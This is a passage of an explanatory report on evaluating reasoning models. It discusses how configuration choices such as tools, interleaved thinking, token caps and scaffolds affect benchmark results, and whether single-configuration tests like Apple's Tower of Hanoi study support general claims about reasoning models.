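# Whether Tests Without Tools or Interleaved Thinking Support General Claims About Reasoning Models

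## What reasoning models are and the ways they can be run

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies sell access to such models, mainly for mathematics, programming and work that takes many steps. Some researchers have tested a few of these models, run in one particular way, and drawn conclusions about reasoning models in general.

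Suppose a researcher asks a model to write out every move of a puzzle whose shortest solution has 255 moves, and the model goes wrong partway. The researcher then lets the same model write and run a short program, which prints all 255 moves correctly. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple's study of reasoning models on puzzles, reported failures like the first, beginning at about that length. The researcher could draw opposite conclusions about whether reasoning models can solve long puzzles, depending on whether the model was allowed to run a program.

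### From a way of prompting to a kind of model

Written-out reasoning began as a prompting technique. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) collects early results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 solved 15.6% of the problems with a standard prompt and 46.9% with a "chain-of-thought" prompt, which contains step-by-step worked examples. Mialon and colleagues were cautious about the word "reasoning" and offered a pragmatic reading, in which the model gets more computation steps before it has to answer.

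Developers train reasoning models to have this habit. OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models* describes o3 and o4-mini, two of the company's earlier reasoning models, as language models "trained with reinforcement learning to perform reasoning", which means the training rewarded good outputs. According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) for a problem. These tokens are hidden from customers but still take up room in the context window, the stretch of text a model can work with at once.

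If an evaluator caps the output too low, the model can use all the available tokens on reasoning and stop before giving a visible answer. Marking that empty reply wrong measures the effect of the cap and may not measure the model's ability at all. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

The token cap is one part of a *configuration*, which is everything the evaluator fixes when testing a model: the reasoning setting, token cap, tools, surrounding software, prompt and number of attempts.

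### A four-disk puzzle, run three ways

Tower of Hanoi has short rules, and a simple program can check any proposed solution. Disks of different sizes are stacked by size on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks from peg A to peg C, the player moves the top $n-1$ to B, the largest to C, and then the $n-1$ from B to C. This takes $T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1$ moves, with $T(1) = 1$, so $T(n) = 2^n - 1$, which is 15 moves for four disks and 255 for eight.

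If the disks are numbered from 1, the smallest, and "1B" means "disk 1 goes to peg B", the four-disk solution is 1B, 2C, 1C, 3B, 1A, 2B, 1B, 4C, 1C, 2A, 1A, 3C, 1B, 2C, 1C.

In **single-pass generation**, the model receives one prompt and writes its reasoning and answer in one stretch, without outside feedback. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses this as its baseline for Tower of Hanoi, with "no interaction with the environment". Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* uses "a single pass" more narrowly, for a model that answers without reasoning first.

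Opening with 1C instead of 1B is legal, and would be right for three disks or five. But if the model then follows the usual pattern, the three small disks are on C after seven moves, and disk 4 cannot go there. No outside signal reports the problem. A reasoning model may still catch it by rereading its own working, but it can check only against text it wrote itself. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a transcript with no such check. The small model Qwen3-4B, running without a reasoning phase, made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, for which a correct solution has 127 moves. It produced 40 more invalid steps and stopped at step 63, stating that all the disks had reached C.

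In **tool use**, the model issues a command, such as one to run code, and receives the result before it continues. For this puzzle, the obvious tool is a code interpreter. The model writes a recursive function of a few lines and calls the interpreter to run it with $n = 4$. The interpreter returns the 15 moves as text, and the model copies them into its answer.

When the model writes a program, it no longer has to track the board through 15 moves, but it does have to state the recursion correctly and name the pegs in the right order. Going from four disks to eight changes one digit of the program but makes the single-pass answer 17 times as long. An evaluator could also supply a simulator that accepts one move at a time and returns either the new board or an error. The model would still have to plan the moves, but the simulator would return an error for the blocked disk at move eight.

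**Interleaved thinking** is reasoning after tool results as well as at the start. A model can have access to tools without being able to do this. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows the difference with a question that needs a calculator and then a database. Without interleaving, the model reasons only at the start, then calls the calculator, queries the database and answers. With interleaving, it can also reason after each result before deciding what to do next.

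The Chinese developer MiniMax (2026), in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, writes such a run as a sequence of reasoning $r$, action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$r_1 \to a_1 \to o_1 \to r_2 \to a_2 \to o_2 \to \cdots$$

In a four-disk run, for example, the model might decide in $r_1$ to use recursion. In $a_1$ it runs a program with two pegs swapped, so $o_1$ is a list of 15 legal moves that leaves the tower on B. In $r_2$ it compares that end position with the request and finds the swap. It runs the corrected program in $a_2$, and $o_2$ ends with the tower on C. Without $r_2$, the model would have to go straight from the faulty list to another command or an answer. It might still do the right thing, but it couldn't first work out what had gone wrong.

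There are two versions of this configuration. Let $H_t$ be the conversation history at step $t$, and let $\oplus$ mean "append". If the software keeps earlier reasoning, then

$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus (r_t, a_t) \oplus o_t$$

and if it deletes the reasoning, then

$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t.$$

If its earlier reasoning is deleted, the model in the Hanoi example writes its final answer from a history that contains two programs and their outputs, but not the remark about swapped pegs. Little is lost with 15 moves, since the model can reread them. MiniMax argues that in longer tasks, a model without its earlier reasoning has to keep re-deriving its constraints and partial conclusions, and reports gains from keeping the reasoning.

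An evaluation described as using interleaved thinking may or may not have kept the model's earlier reasoning in context, and the evaluator may not have chosen which. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models by default left reasoning from earlier turns out of the context; the GPT-5.6 models keep it by default. The default also differs between generations of Anthropic's Claude models. These defaults matter less within a single task, because Anthropic counts a whole loop of tool calls as one turn. But the evaluator's own software has to send the reasoning back with each tool result in that loop, and it may fail to do so. Willison (2025) quotes a complaint from MiniMax that many applications left it out. More recently, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that for some models and accounts the company's servers return an error if the software has altered earlier messages, unless the developer agrees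 to drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping it can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces.

### Scaffolds, and how developers expect people to run these models

A language model only produces text, so separate software has to recognise when that text is a command, run it, put the result into the context and call the model again. This software, the *scaffold*, also supplies tools, manages the model's context and determines when the model stops. Many authors call it a harness. In their survey of such systems, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model together with a harness, and give the harness six jobs: presenting observations, managing context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking or governing the run.

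In MiniMax's own web-search tests, the scaffold discards all earlier replies and tool results once the run has used 30% of the maximum context. A scaffold also doesn't have to offer any tools. *LEAD* (2026) includes a version of Tower of Hanoi in which the model receives only the current board, returns one move and the resulting board, and then starts afresh from that new board. The model has no interpreter in this setup, and it doesn't write the whole solution in one continuous response.

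Developers expect customers to run current models with tools. OpenAI's guide, as of November 2026, recommends reasoning models for "multi-step agentic workflows" and describes models that can think between tool calls. Anthropic makes interleaved thinking automatic on every model that supports its "adaptive" setting, in which the model determines when and how deeply to think. These documents are good evidence of what the companies offer, but weaker evidence of how they train the models or how customers use them.

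MiniMax's fine-tuning examples alternate reasoning with actions and observations, and its reinforcement learning uses agent, coding, reasoning and general tasks. Guo and colleagues report that developers across the field increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the models themselves. But MiniMax also trains on examples without tools, so that the model can reason unaided. A single-pass test of such a model therefore exercises part of what its developer trained it to do.

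### Four claims that one result might seem to support

Return to the researcher whose model failed at the 255-move puzzle. Four sentences might go into the paper, each broader than the one before:

1. This model scored *s* in this configuration.
2. This model cannot do the task in this configuration.
3. This model cannot do the task.
4. Reasoning models cannot do the task.

A score reported with its configuration describes how a model performed under those conditions. For example, MiniMax reports that its M2.7 model scored 57.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and states the scaffold, computing resources, two-hour limit and number of trials (four). A reader may doubt that the tasks are good ones, but the claim applies only to those runs.

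Saying that a model cannot solve a problem in a given configuration is a stronger claim than saying that it failed in one run. Models usually sample their output, so results vary, and a model that succeeds one time in ten will probably fail a single run. Occasionally, arithmetic is enough to show that a model cannot succeed. At ten tokens a move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks takes about 328,000 tokens. MiniMax-M2 has a context window of 192,000 tokens, so it cannot write that solution in one stretch, however well it reasons.

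"This model cannot do the task" covers every configuration. Let $C$ be the set of configurations in which someone could run model $m$, and let $S(m,c,x)$ mean that $m$ succeeds at task $x$ in configuration $c$. Then

$$m \text{ can do } x: \ \exists c \in C,\ S(m,c,x) \qquad\qquad m \text{ cannot do } x: \ \forall c \in C,\ \neg S(m,c,x).$$

One success is enough to establish the statement on the left, but one failure is only one of the cases covered by the statement on the right, and nobody has a full list of the others. "Reasoning models cannot do the task" also covers every other reasoning model, including future ones unless the author sets a date. A *class-level claim* is a conclusion like this one, about "reasoning models", "LLMs" or "AI" rather than the named models and configurations tested.

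The text-davinci-002 figures show how far off an inference from one configuration can be. Someone who saw only the 15.6% might have concluded that the model could not do most of what it did with a better prompt. Adding a tool does not always help, though. In the same table from Mialon and colleagues, adding a calculator to chain-of-thought prompting left text-davinci-002 at 46.9%, while Google's PaLM rose from 54% to 58%. *Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to get the best performance a model is capable of, and how much a failure counts depends mainly on that effort. If evaluators have tried good prompts, generous budgets, suitable tools and repeated attempts, continued failure is real evidence, though not proof, that the model cannot do the task.

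A success also needs checking. The model may have been lucky, or it may have reproduced a solution from its training data, which is a real concern with a puzzle this old. One correct run is also weak evidence of reliability. Moreover, a success shows what a model can do in the configuration that produced it, so the run with the interpreter shows that this model can solve the 255-move puzzle *with an interpreter*. That refutes the claim "reasoning models cannot solve long puzzles", taken literally. Whether the model can keep track of 255 moves unaided is a separate question. The single-pass failure is relevant evidence, but one run with one prompt doesn't settle it.

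## The statistics of generalising from one configuration

A researcher who gives five reasoning models the same 100 puzzles, each in a single pass, has sampled models and puzzles but has used only one configuration. An error bar computed from the scores can show how much they might have changed with a different 100 puzzles, but not with a different configuration, because the configuration never varied.

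Psychologists met this problem in educational and clinical testing. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner. In *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues developed generalizability theory to separate these influences. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (1965), an earlier paper by Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, describes the theory as being about how well a researcher can infer a "universe" score from a set of observations.

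The *object of measurement* is whatever the score should describe, here the pupil. A *facet* is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the question or the examiner. The *universe score* is the average the pupil would get over every question and examiner to which the researcher wants to generalise. The researcher has to choose that universe, and marks that are good evidence about a narrow universe can be poor evidence about a broad one.

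For reasoning models, the object is usually the model, and the facets include the task and every part of the configuration. Researchers have made the most useful estimates for the scaffold, so the formulas below use it to stand for the configuration. In this scheme, a single-pass test has a scaffold that calls the model once and offers no tools.

### Splitting a score into parts

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to tests in which a model either solves a task or fails it. They work with the log-odds of success, $\eta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance of success. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log-odds of 1 mean about 73%. For task $i$, model $m$ and scaffold $a$, they write

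$$\eta_{ima} = \beta_0 + u_i + u_m + u_a + u_{im} + u_{ia} + u_{ma}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the overall average. The next three terms are *main effects*, which measure how easy the task is, how good the model is and how much the scaffold helps, each averaged over everything else. The last three are *interactions*. For example, $u_{ma}$ is how much better or worse one model does with one scaffold than the model's general strength and the scaffold's general quality would predict.

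Suppose model P solves 60% of tasks in one scaffold and 70% in another, while model Q solves 50% and 60%. Changing the scaffold raises both scores by ten points, and P stays ahead. If Q instead went from 50% to 80%, it would overtake P, but a researcher who had used only the first scaffold would still rank P first.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a small real example of model rankings changing with the scaffold. It tested three models in four scaffolds on simulated retail customer service. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third. But the margins were tiny. Sonnet led Haiku by one task in three scaffolds and by three tasks in the fourth, so chance could account for some of the reordering.

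Each kind of effect has a variance, called a *variance component*. If $\mathrm{var}(M)$ is large, models differ a lot in general strength. If $\mathrm{var}(MA)$ is large, which model is best depends heavily on the scaffold.

### The reliability of a ranking

Suppose every model attempts the same $n_i$ tasks in each of $n_a$ scaffolds. For the reliability of the resulting model ranking, Hardy and colleagues give

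$$R = \frac{\mathrm{var}(M)}{\mathrm{var}(M) + \dfrac{\mathrm{var}(IM)}{n_i} + \dfrac{\mathrm{var}(MA)}{n_a} + \dfrac{\mathrm{var}(e)}{n_i n_a}}.$$

- $\mathrm{var}(M)$ is the variance of the models' general strength, which is what the researcher wants to measure.
- $\mathrm{var}(IM)$ is the variance of the task–model interaction, which comes from models being better at some tasks than others.
- $\mathrm{var}(MA)$ is the variance of the model–scaffold interaction.
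- $\mathrm{var}(e)$ is the residual. It covers luck from run to run, along with any advantage specific to one combination of task, model and scaffold. On the log-odds scale it has a conventional value of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29.

The divisors appear because averaging over $n$ independent draws divides their variance by $n$. $R$ doesn't include the main effects of task and scaffold, because a hard task or a helpful scaffold shifts every model's score equally and doesn't change the models' order. $R$ ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' observed scores and their universe scores.

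As the number of tasks grows without limit, both terms containing $n_i$ shrink to zero, which leaves

$$\lim_{n_i \to \infty} R = \frac{\mathrm{var}(M)}{\mathrm{var}(M) + \mathrm{var}(MA)/n_a}.$$

With one scaffold, the ceiling is $\mathrm{var}(M)/(\mathrm{var}(M)+\mathrm{var}(MA))$. Adding tasks can't raise it, because the same model–scaffold advantages affect the scores on every task.

Here is an invented example, with $\mathrm{var}(M)=1$, $\mathrm{var}(IM)=1$, $\mathrm{var}(MA)=0.5$ and $\mathrm{var}(e)=3.29$:

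| Design | Task–model term | Model–scaffold term | Residual term | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scaffold, 100 tasks | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.65 |
| One scaffold, unlimited tasks | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Four scaffolds, the same 25 tasks in each | 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0.83 |

The design with 100 tasks in one scaffold and the design with four scaffolds both use 100 trials per model. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the single-scaffold test orders about 80% of randomly chosen pairs of models correctly, and the four-scaffold test about 87%. Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to infinity would barely improve the single-scaffold test's accuracy.

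The advantage of using four scaffolds depends on the value chosen for $\mathrm{var}(MA)$. If it were zero, the researcher would do slightly better by running all 100 trials on different tasks in one scaffold (0.96 against 0.93). The interaction therefore has to be measured to establish whether varying the configuration is worthwhile.

### What one configuration leaves out

A researcher with only one scaffold cannot make that measurement. Averaged over many tasks, model $m$'s log-odds in scaffold $a$ are $\beta_0 + u_a + (u_m + u_{ma})$. The researcher observes the two terms in brackets only as a sum, so can estimate only their combined variance, which is 1.5 in the example. The data would look the same whether models differed only in general strength ($\mathrm{var}(M)=1.5$, $\mathrm{var}(MA)=0$) or only in how well they suited this scaffold ($\mathrm{var}(M)=0$, $\mathrm{var}(MA)=1.5$). The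 ceiling on reliability is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The usual check, drawing new tasks and seeing whether the ranking holds, doesn't solve this. In the example it would suggest a reliability of $1.5/(1.5+0.043)$, or about 0.97, where the formula gives 0.65. The higher figure is right for ranking these models *in this scaffold*, because the model–scaffold advantage is then part of what the researcher wants to measure. A researcher can rely on it to conclude that one model beats another in single-pass generation, but not that it is better in general.

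Researchers who test only one configuration can use another study's estimate of the variance they couldn't measure. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam describe college staff using the published reliability of an aptitude test to judge the scores they collect themselves. But the estimate has to come from a similar range of conditions, and there may be no good estimate for single-pass tests of reasoning models.

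Claims about absolute ability need more evidence than rankings do. "Reasoning models fail at eight disks" compares a score with a fixed standard, so a scaffold that helps every model equally can overturn it without changing their order. For such claims Hardy and colleagues use a stricter coefficient, which puts the main effects back into the error:

$$\Phi = \frac{\mathrm{var}(M)}{\mathrm{var}(M) + \dfrac{\mathrm{var}(I)+\mathrm{var}(IM)}{n_i} + \dfrac{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(MA)}{n_a} + \dfrac{\mathrm{var}(IA)+\mathrm{var}(e)}{n_i n_a}}.$$

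$\mathrm{var}(I)$ is the variance of task difficulty, $\mathrm{var}(A)$ is the variance of general scaffold quality, and $\mathrm{var}(IA)$ is the variance of the task–scaffold interaction. If $\mathrm{var}(A)$ is also 0.5 in the invented example, the ceiling for one scaffold falls from 0.67 to $1/(1+0.5+0.5) = 0.50$.

The models are a sample too. A class-level claim concerns an average over models, most of which the researcher has not tested. Suppose the researcher tests $n_m$ models in $n_a$ scaffolds, on so many tasks that the choice of tasks no longer matters. It follows from the same decomposition that the variance of the estimated class average is

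$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(M)}{n_m} + \frac{\mathrm{var}(A)}{n_a} + \frac{\mathrm{var}(MA)}{n_m n_a}.$$

With the invented values, five models in one scaffold give a variance of 0.80. Twenty models in one scaffold give 0.575, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5 because they all share the scaffold's effect. Five models in four scaffolds, which also makes 20 combinations, give 0.35. Testing many models in the same single-pass setup therefore supports a class-level claim less strongly than the number of models suggests.

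Even this calculation overstates the support for a general claim, because it treats the models as independent draws. Real samples often include several models from one developer, and they can't include models that don't exist yet.

### Estimates from agent leaderboards

Hardy and colleagues' main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a testing project based at Princeton University. The data cover 29,923 runs, with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks. Each setting of a model's reasoning effort counts as a separate model. Some of the models, such as GPT-4.1, are not reasoning models, so the results concern language models more broadly.

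The results differ greatly depending on whether the analysis ranks systems or their underlying models. A system is a fixed pair of model and scaffold, so any advantage from the scaffold counts toward its strength. In a ranking of models, only differences that persist across scaffolds count. The table gives median estimates for both rankings.

| Benchmark | Models | Scaffolds | Model–scaffold pairs tested | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
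|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 18 | 2 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 2 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 17 | 3 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 2 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
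| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 3 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 13 | 2 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

Every benchmark has high reliability for ranking systems, at 0.935 or above, but reliability for ranking the underlying models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. At 0.148, again assuming roughly normal scores, a test would put about 63% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The largest gain in reliability for models from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web, which tests models on live websites, already has 300 tasks, and infinitely many would raise its figure by only 0.005.

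The figures for models seem to describe rankings made with a single scaffold. For CORE-Bench Hard, applying the formula to the published variance shares gives about 0.83 for one scaffold and 0.93 for three, and the reported value is 0.841. The figures are therefore directly relevant to tests run in one configuration. Low values are not fixed properties of these benchmarks, because they depend on the number of scaffolds.

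Hardy and colleagues also estimate *inter-scaffold reliability*, which measures how closely the models' results under two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree if both used the same tasks. Examiners use a similar measure to check whether two markers agree. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where models have to reproduce the results of published papers. So the scaffold may matter little for one kind of work and a great deal for another, and a finding on one benchmark isn't enough to draw conclusions about the rest.

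Scaffolds also affected which tasks got solved. In the pooled analysis of all nine benchmarks, there was an 84% probability that differences between scaffolds varied more from task to task than differences between models did. The general effect of scaffolds was about as large as that of models, with standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.78 on the log-odds scale. A shift of 0.79 would raise a model's chance of success from 50% to 69%. But the 95% interval for the scaffold figure runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

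Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and on several their reliability stayed near zero however many tasks the analysis added. Hardy and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks have too little signal to score models reliably in absolute terms. Most of the claims this report examines are absolute claims about what reasoning models can or cannot do.

The individual estimates are imprecise because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models produced 14 model–scaffold pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two did. The low figures for models on those benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical assumptions used to fill in the missing pairs. SciCode's high figure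 also needs care, because every model scored below 10% there, and the log-odds scale gives higher reliabilities than raw percentages when scores are that low.

The broad pattern is more robust and does not depend on any one model. When any single model was removed from the pooled data, the share of variance due to models stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%. The pooled analysis also estimates each model's general strength. These estimates agreed better with results on four outside benchmarks than a plain average of scores did (a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46). However, three of those comparisons used only six or seven models, and the improvement was not statistically conclusive on any single benchmark.

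Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. If they are all about equally strong, $\mathrm{var}(M)$ is small and the ranking becomes unreliable, even with the same tasks and scaffolds. A test that ranked the models of 2023 reliably might not do so for current ones.

### Where the sampling model fits badly

Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam's 1965 paper covered only observations made under conditions "randomly sampled from the universe", but nobody chooses scaffolds at random. Hardy and colleagues call scaffolds "selected artifacts" and note that developers often build them alongside the benchmarks. Most benchmarks in their data have a general-purpose scaffold and one tailored to the benchmark. This deliberate contrast could overstate how much two typical scaffolds differ. It could also understate the range, since both scaffolds come from developers who were trying to make agents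 succeed. Hardy and colleagues also say that the data cannot support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

This weakens the numbers more than the argument. The confounding of $u_m$ with $u_{ma}$ follows from the algebra, whichever scaffold is chosen. But a figure such as 0.148 describes this collection of scaffolds and may not hold for another.

A larger gap for this report is that the leaderboard mostly compares agent scaffolds with one another, so it provides little evidence about the difference between a single pass and an agent with tools. That difference could well be larger than the difference between two agents, as the 255-move puzzle suggests. It is also a different sort of facet. When only a few conditions matter and a researcher can name them, the researcher can run the same models in each and report the differences directly, without treating the conditions as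 random draws from a population.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compares direct single calls with three scaffolds, using 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, and the model–scaffold interaction another 0.5%. These small shares still matter, because most of the variance in single answers is noise that averages away, and differences between the models themselves explained only 1.5%. The small average effect also obscures effects in opposite directions. On one benchmark, a scaffold that splits questions among several calls made Claude Opus 4.6 score much worse than in direct calls and Llama 4 much better.

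Gringras estimates the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The low estimate is easy to overinterpret because it rests on five models, and the largest source of variation, at about 59%, was that models did better on some benchmarks than on others. It is therefore stronger evidence against merging different benchmarks into one score than against relying on direct calls. The benchmarks measure such things as social bias and flattery of the user, so they can't show how much a code interpreter would change a mathematics score.

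The universe score is an average over scaffolds, which suits some claims better than others. It suits a claim about how well a model will do in typical use, provided the scaffolds in the study resemble the ones people use. A claim about what a model *can* do needs only one success, so it concerns the maximum:

$$\text{typical performance: } \operatorname{mean}_a\, \eta_{ma} \qquad\qquad \text{best attainable performance: } \max_a\, \eta_{ma}$$

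where $\eta_{ma}$ is model $m$'s log-odds in scaffold $a$, averaged over tasks.

In the invented example, the scaffold's general effect and its interaction with the model have a combined variance of $0.5+0.5=1$. If these effects are normally distributed, the best of four randomly chosen scaffolds will on average be 1.03 log-odds better than a single random one, and the best of ten will be 1.54 better. A model with a 50% chance of success in an average scaffold would have about a 74% chance with the best of four and 82% with the best of ten. A test in one arbitrary scaffold therefore tends to understate the best a model can do. Adding tasks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the understatement.

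Random sampling is also a poor way to look for a maximum. Evaluators who want the best performance choose promising scaffolds and improve them, and one good choice may outperform ten random ones. The normal distribution can also be a poor fit, because some configurations make success impossible, as a short context window does for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi in a single pass. If a model's success rates in four scaffolds were 0%, 0%, 0% and 95%, the average would be about 24%. That average is a fair forecast for someone who picks one of the four at random, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can do the task.

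## Two studies with broad conclusions: puzzle collapse and incoherent errors

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025 and later revised, tested five reasoning models on four puzzles, in a single pass without tools, and drew a conclusion about "current approaches" to reasoning in general. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), used a wider mix of tasks and predicted how advanced AI systems will fail. Both studies contain useful measurements, but other explanations also fit much of the data.

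### Apple's four puzzles

Apple's researchers used puzzles because their results on mathematics tests were hard to interpret. They had compared reasoning models with closely matched models that answer without a reasoning phase, allowing both the same number of tokens. Both did about equally well on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME. The lead may have grown because the 2025 problems needed more reasoning, or because the 2024 problems were in the models' training data. Human entrants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, so the newer problems may have been easier, which would count against the first explanation.

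A researcher can make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a program can check every move. Besides Tower of Hanoi, Apple used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers stand in a row with a gap between the colours. The colours must swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving one top block at a time.

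Most of the experiments in *The Illusion of Thinking* compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without a reasoning phase. The researchers chose these models because they could read the reasoning text. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model distilled from R1, but only for accuracy. All of these models date from the winter of 2024–25, so the results describe an earlier generation.

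The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers analysed 25 replies from each model at each puzzle size, and kept only replies in the requested format, which included a complete list of moves. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but an unnecessarily long solution still counted as correct.

The sample of five reasoning models is effectively smaller, because two are o3-mini at different settings, a third is R1, and a fourth was trained on R1's outputs. All five also ran in essentially the same configuration.

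### What happened as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the models without a reasoning phase did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On middle-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero, which is the *collapse* the study is known for. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks.

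The models also used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to use fewer, even though most replies were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Apple's researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on how these models scale their reasoning. But a model that recognised a long mechanical task and gave up on it early would show the same drop as a model that could reason no further. OpenAI hides o3-mini's reasoning, so nobody outside the company could check which explanation applied to it.

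The researchers could read Claude's reasoning, and they ran every solution it tried through a simulator. With one to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. With five to seven disks, correct solutions tended to come later in the reasoning. With eight or more disks, almost none of the solutions it tried were correct.

The paper's abstract reports that frontier reasoning models collapse "beyond certain complexities", which is fairly close to what the researchers observed. The conclusion goes further, suggesting that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The word "may" qualifies the claim, and the researchers acknowledge that puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". But "current approaches" includes models they did not test, and a fundamental barrier should appear in more than one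 configuration. Apple defended leaving tools out as necessary for measuring reasoning, and other researchers have since rerun Tower of Hanoi with tools.

### Long answers multiply small errors

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the other moves. It then completes a solution of $L$ moves with probability $p^L$. For the shortest Tower of Hanoi solutions, that gives these chances of a perfect answer:

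| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | under 0.01% | about 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

In the middle row, the model solves most eight-disk puzzles but almost no 12-disk puzzles, even though its accuracy on each move is the same. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. We should therefore expect a steep fall in accuracy from a model with a small, constant error rate per move, and the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses some ability at a certain puzzle size.

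DeepSeek-R1's results are consistent with this. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, it solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of replies and collapsed at nine disks. Over the 255 moves that eight disks require, an 18.2% success rate corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, R1 would solve nine disks about 3% of the time and would have a 43% chance of never succeeding in 25 replies.

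The River Crossing results are harder to explain this way. With three pairs, the shortest solution has only 11 crossings, and a model with 99.3% accuracy per move would complete it about 93% of the time. The reasoning models mostly failed, with first errors as early as the fourth crossing. Claude failed this puzzle although it almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. So accuracy per move must vary a great deal between puzzles, and solution length explains only some of the failures.

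Apple's researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. This is plausible, though they didn't test it, but it fits poorly with their conclusion. If unfamiliarity caused the failures, then the failures are evidence about what developers had put in the training data, which they could change without changing the approach.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

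Critics objected that some Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out. In response, the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops every case above 12 disks and notes that collapse begins at 100 to 200 moves, well within the models' output limits.

The reply is convincing for eight to ten disks, since the 1,023 moves for ten disks take about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. It is less clear whether the reply holds for twelve disks. The final list alone would take about 41,000 tokens, and Apple's prompt also told the models to write out the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. Writing the list at least twice would take at least 82,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. The largest case in the revised study may therefore still be impossible for a model that follows the instructions.

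Another objection concerned River Crossing with six or more pairs, which has no solution with the three-seat boat Apple used.

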